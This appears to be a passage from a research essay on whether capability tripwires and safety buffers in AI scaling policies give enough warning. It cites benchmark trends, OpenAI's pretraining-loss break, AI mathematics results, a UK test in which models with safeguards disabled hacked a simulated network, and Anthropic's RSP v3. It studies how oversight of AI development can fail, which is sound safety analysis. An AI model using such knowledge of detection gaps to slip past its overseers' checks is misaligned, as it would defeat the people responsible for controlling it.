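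A commenter replied that a laboratory looking specifically for signs of a dangerous capability should notice them before the capability arrives, and that safety buffers were a good solution. The commenter argued that more sensitive tests could make detection almost as likely as anyone wanted, so the difficulty was "an engineering problem" and not a flaw in the core assumption. Vaniver agreed that buffers help but thought they still left a hard decision, such as whether Anthropic should go ahead with the next fourfold increase in scale if its researchers saw a 10% chance that it would produce a model needing stronger security.

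The commenter is right that a wide enough buffer can deal with any jump of known size, but nobody in the exchange estimated how large a jump the buffer had to absorb. Vaniver also worried that the policy might handle the first dangerous threshold well and so create false confidence about later ones.

People can write if-then commitments without first settling the dispute. *The current state of RSPs* argues that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them. This is an advantage of the approach, but the response still has to start in time.

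### Jumps too small for the study to count

The AI Impacts study measured the size of each jump in years of earlier progress, but a buffer is a ratio between two levels of capability, so the study does not directly supply the missing estimate. Converting years to a ratio requires knowing how fast the field was already moving.

| Capability doubles every | A fourfold jump is worth | A ten-year jump multiplies capability by |
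|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 years | about 1,000 |
| 6 months | 1 year | about 1 million |
| 3 months | 6 months | about 1 trillion |

With a doubling time of six months, a jump worth between one and ten years of progress would take a model past a fourfold buffer but be too small to be counted in the study.

The Nagasaki bomb's eleven doublings in explosive power equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate only because explosives had been improving so slowly. In a field that doubles every six months, eleven doublings would equal five and a half years of progress, too little to count as a discontinuity in the study.

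Christiano's defence of continuity has the same problem. In the 2021 debate, he played down AlphaGo partly because its lead over the trend was "more like a few years". A lead of that size is small by the study's standard, and perhaps small enough for his argument about the world economy to hold. But if a capability doubles every six months, three years of progress is a 64-fold jump, sixteen times what a fourfold buffer covers. Someone can therefore agree with Christiano about takeoff and still expect tripwires to fail.

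Neither the rarity of large jumps nor the fact that the study found some therefore proves whether tripwires work. At the ocean liners' rate of improvement, a jump worth a hundred years of progress would have raised the Atlantic speed record from 26 knots to 48, less than double. The study would have called that a large discontinuity, but it would have fitted inside a fourfold buffer.

To decide how wide a buffer should be, a developer needs to know how often a new model beats the previous one by a factor of two, four or ten on the skill that makes it dangerous. This requires measurements of AI models taken months apart, but most of the study's records were years or decades apart.

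## What measured AI progress and company practice show about warning time

Testers now measure new AI models every few weeks, which provides the closely spaced data that historical records lack. On broad measures of ability, growth has sped up and individual jumps have been small. Counts of what the models achieve, such as the number of open mathematics problems solved, have risen much more abruptly.

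### Broad measures of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising about 14 points a year, so the gain equals at most a little over four months of progress. The scores are also not very stable. Lee had earlier reported a score of 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points below the 169 used here, and that difference is more than half the size of the jump.

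METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months by November 2026. This acceleration matters more for tripwires than Fable's five points. A fourfold buffer is two doublings, so it lasts 14 months at the old pace and about seven at the new one. With tests every three months, the minimum warning falls from 11 months to about four.

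The speed-up was visible as it happened. In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that AI would leap to eight-hour tasks by then, but he saw no very large jumps despite much bigger training runs. A developer who re-estimated the trend twice a year would have known that its buffer was shrinking.

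Progress from one model to the next is harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That put Opus 4.6 roughly six months ahead of a seven-month doubling trend, and a jump of that size would use up more than half of a fourfold buffer. But METR was running short of long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been between almost nothing and thirteenfold. A developer with a fourfold buffer could not have told from that result whether the buffer was intact or gone.

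Better statistics help only partly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tripwire needs both a solid trend and a solid estimate of where a model sits on it, and only the trend is fairly solid. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fourfold buffer may therefore give much more safety margin in some parts of the scale than in others.

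### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest change in trend is in pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained by reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one, though the gain is spread over several models.

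gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a fairly mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The published figures fit this explanation because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the old rate mostly reflects a stall, so any later progress would look steep by comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI had little held-out data.

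The break in the loss trend also doesn't appear in Epoch's index or a second capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note about this discrepancy. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. Whatever the reason, a tripwire on loss would have registered a dramatic change in 2026 that a tripwire on either index would have missed.

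### Has anyone looked for a discontinuity?

Nobody appears to have applied AI Impacts' method to the models of 2026. The closest work is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later data. On three measures (the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Grace noticed the same combination in the historical data.

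Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, although it had only about a year of earlier data. Progress sped up on the other three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models. If that explains the acceleration, warning time will probably shrink faster for hacking, where success is easy to verify, than for laboratory biology.

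A developer's rate of progress can also change at a different time from the industry's. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by company and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps because of the same technique. If so, Anthropic could have anticipated its speed-up by watching OpenAI's.

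Outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic's latest models also involved a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph of the company's models and thought the data fitted a jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The graph comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. People inside the companies are therefore best placed to test for a discontinuity.

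### Thirty years of mathematics in six months

In mid-2025, AI's best result in mathematics was a gold medal at a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, AI had helped resolve a large share of the field's famous open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

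By AI Impacts' measure, this is a jump of more than 33 years. At the old rate of fewer than 32 problems in 34 years, 32 problems would have taken more than 34 years, but they took half a year. A jump of that size would easily count as a substantial discontinuity.

But whether this is one jump depends on how often one counts solutions. If they came evenly, at five or six a month, each of the first two months would be more than five years ahead of the trend, which is too little for the study to record. After two surprises in a row, the researchers would have drawn a new, faster trend. The 32 solutions that make a 33-year discontinuity in half-yearly data would therefore make none in monthly data. The size of the jump also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is four solutions a year, the number in the best earlier year, the jump shrinks to seven and a half years.

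The results did not come evenly, however. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems in a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42%, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. Judged by publication date, the progress was about as abrupt as it could be. But OpenAI chose that date, and a model with a modest success rate can produce many results if it is given enough problems. OpenAI had posed about 4,000, so the claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of what the model tried.

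Counts of solved problems also depend on when people record the solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Late recording can't explain the wave of solutions in late 2026, which is far too large and includes the Riemann hypothesis.

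The contest medals came about a year before AI solved famous open problems, so Christiano could fairly say that weaker versions preceded the strong one. But few people could have used the medals to predict when the strong version would arrive. As late as August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) rated acceleration in mathematics as likely but hard to benchmark. If solving famous open problems had been the dangerous capability, the world would have had plenty of signs but none it could have used as an alarm.

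### A network that no model had beaten

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similarly abrupt change in a capability that really is dangerous, breaking into company networks. It tests AI models on simulated ones. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's small, weakly defended network, and the institute went on to build harder ones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that on the hardest network, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, without human help.

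The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network also had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the models a head start. These caveats limit what the test shows about attacks on real companies, but they explain less of the difference between models. The speed of progress surprised the institute itself, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

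The Epoch index shows no comparable jump between the two generations. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166, a difference equal to less than four months of progress. A developer relying on this general index would have seen Astra as an ordinary new model.

### How a pass/fail test makes a jump

A pass/fail test can make steady improvement look sudden. If a task has fifty steps and one mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the fiftieth power.

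| Reliability on each step | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 90% |

When a model's success rate on each step of a long task rises from 90% to 99.8%, a tester who scores only the outcome sees the model go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The three replied that this suddenness often came from how the abilities were scored. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, its sharp improvement became smooth.

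This only partly explains the UK result. In the table, going from 8% to 90% requires cutting the error rate on each step from 5% to 0.2%, a 25-fold improvement, which is large for a single generation of models. A bottleneck may be a better explanation. Every earlier model may have failed at the same step, much as short range kept aircraft from setting the Atlantic speed record until 1919.

Calling sudden jumps a "mirage" also offers little comfort when the danger itself is pass/fail. An attacker who gets through most of a network's defences and then stops has done little damage. Partial scores could still give earlier warning, but the institute could hardly have listed every step to score beforehand, because it had planted no deliberate way into its hardest network and the models found routes it had not created for them.

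Other outcome tests may be approaching the same kind of change. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models had gone in six months from struggling to beat a difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic setting. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. That result doesn't show whether the next model will meet the standard or whether it will take years.

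Researchers do not yet have an established method for forecasting such thresholds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but this forecast covers only general strength. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. He had made the same argument against Christiano five years earlier.

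### The alarm that nobody could interpret

The best-documented case of a company acting on its own tripwire involved no visible jump in capability. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then and led the policy's rewrite.

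He calls the gap between these two states of evidence the "grey zone". He now thinks it was a mistake for METR's original proposal to rely, in effect, on a single line that a model would cross while there was still time to prevent serious risk, but late enough for a warning to persuade governments.

The grey zone exists partly because there is a buffer. An alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level is supposed to go off while the AI model is still safe, so there is no proof of danger when it does. The buffer model leaves out the possibility that nobody may recognise the dangerous level when it is reached, either. At Greenblatt's doubling time for 2025, nine months was enough for two doublings on software tasks. If biological skills grew at roughly that pace, Anthropic's models crossed the equivalent of a fourfold buffer, and nobody could say whether they had reached the dangerous level.

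The early warning did help. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with such weapons, because the target was public and many teams had to cooperate to meet it. But people also generally took the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers once models reached the next thresholds. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of that happening within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing development, potentially for years. Earlier alarms would not have solved this, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, even two years of warning requires a buffer of about a hundredfold.

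### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally whenever safeguards fell short. The old list of safeguards for each threshold became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic instead committed to publishing a Roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, and Risk Reports that cover all its models, including those it uses only internally.

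Karnofsky mainly argues that a pause in the grey zone would probably fail, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity and the public would think the company had raised a false alarm. He also says that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down at great cost. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

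That admission is a good reason not to attach a ruinous penalty to an ambiguous test, and an equally good reason not to let a company judge its own test results. Version 3 moves towards external review, which Karnofsky describes as quite experimental.

Some objected that the change signaled a race to the bottom, since Anthropic was the first company to abandon the ambition openly. Karnofsky replied that no leading company would have paused for long under such a policy anyway, so it was better to admit this early. Others asked why Anthropic didn't keep the promise and rely on its escape clause, which let it continue if rivals pressed ahead. He expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers to drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

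The objection that the new policy leaves companies free to do nothing is harder to answer. Karnofsky concedes that the policy's text doesn't require the reports or roadmaps to be good, and he hopes outsiders will compare them and shame companies that produce weak ones. This might work for slow, visible failures, but it seems a poor substitute for a pause if a model crosses a threshold between reports.

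By late 2026 the companies were discussing another kind of tripwire. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve, but warned that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which Mowshowitz thinks was behind most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A limit on loss alone would have detected little at OpenAI in those years besides GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Reasoning models appeared during the same period, and Anthropic's ASL-3 tripwire was triggered.
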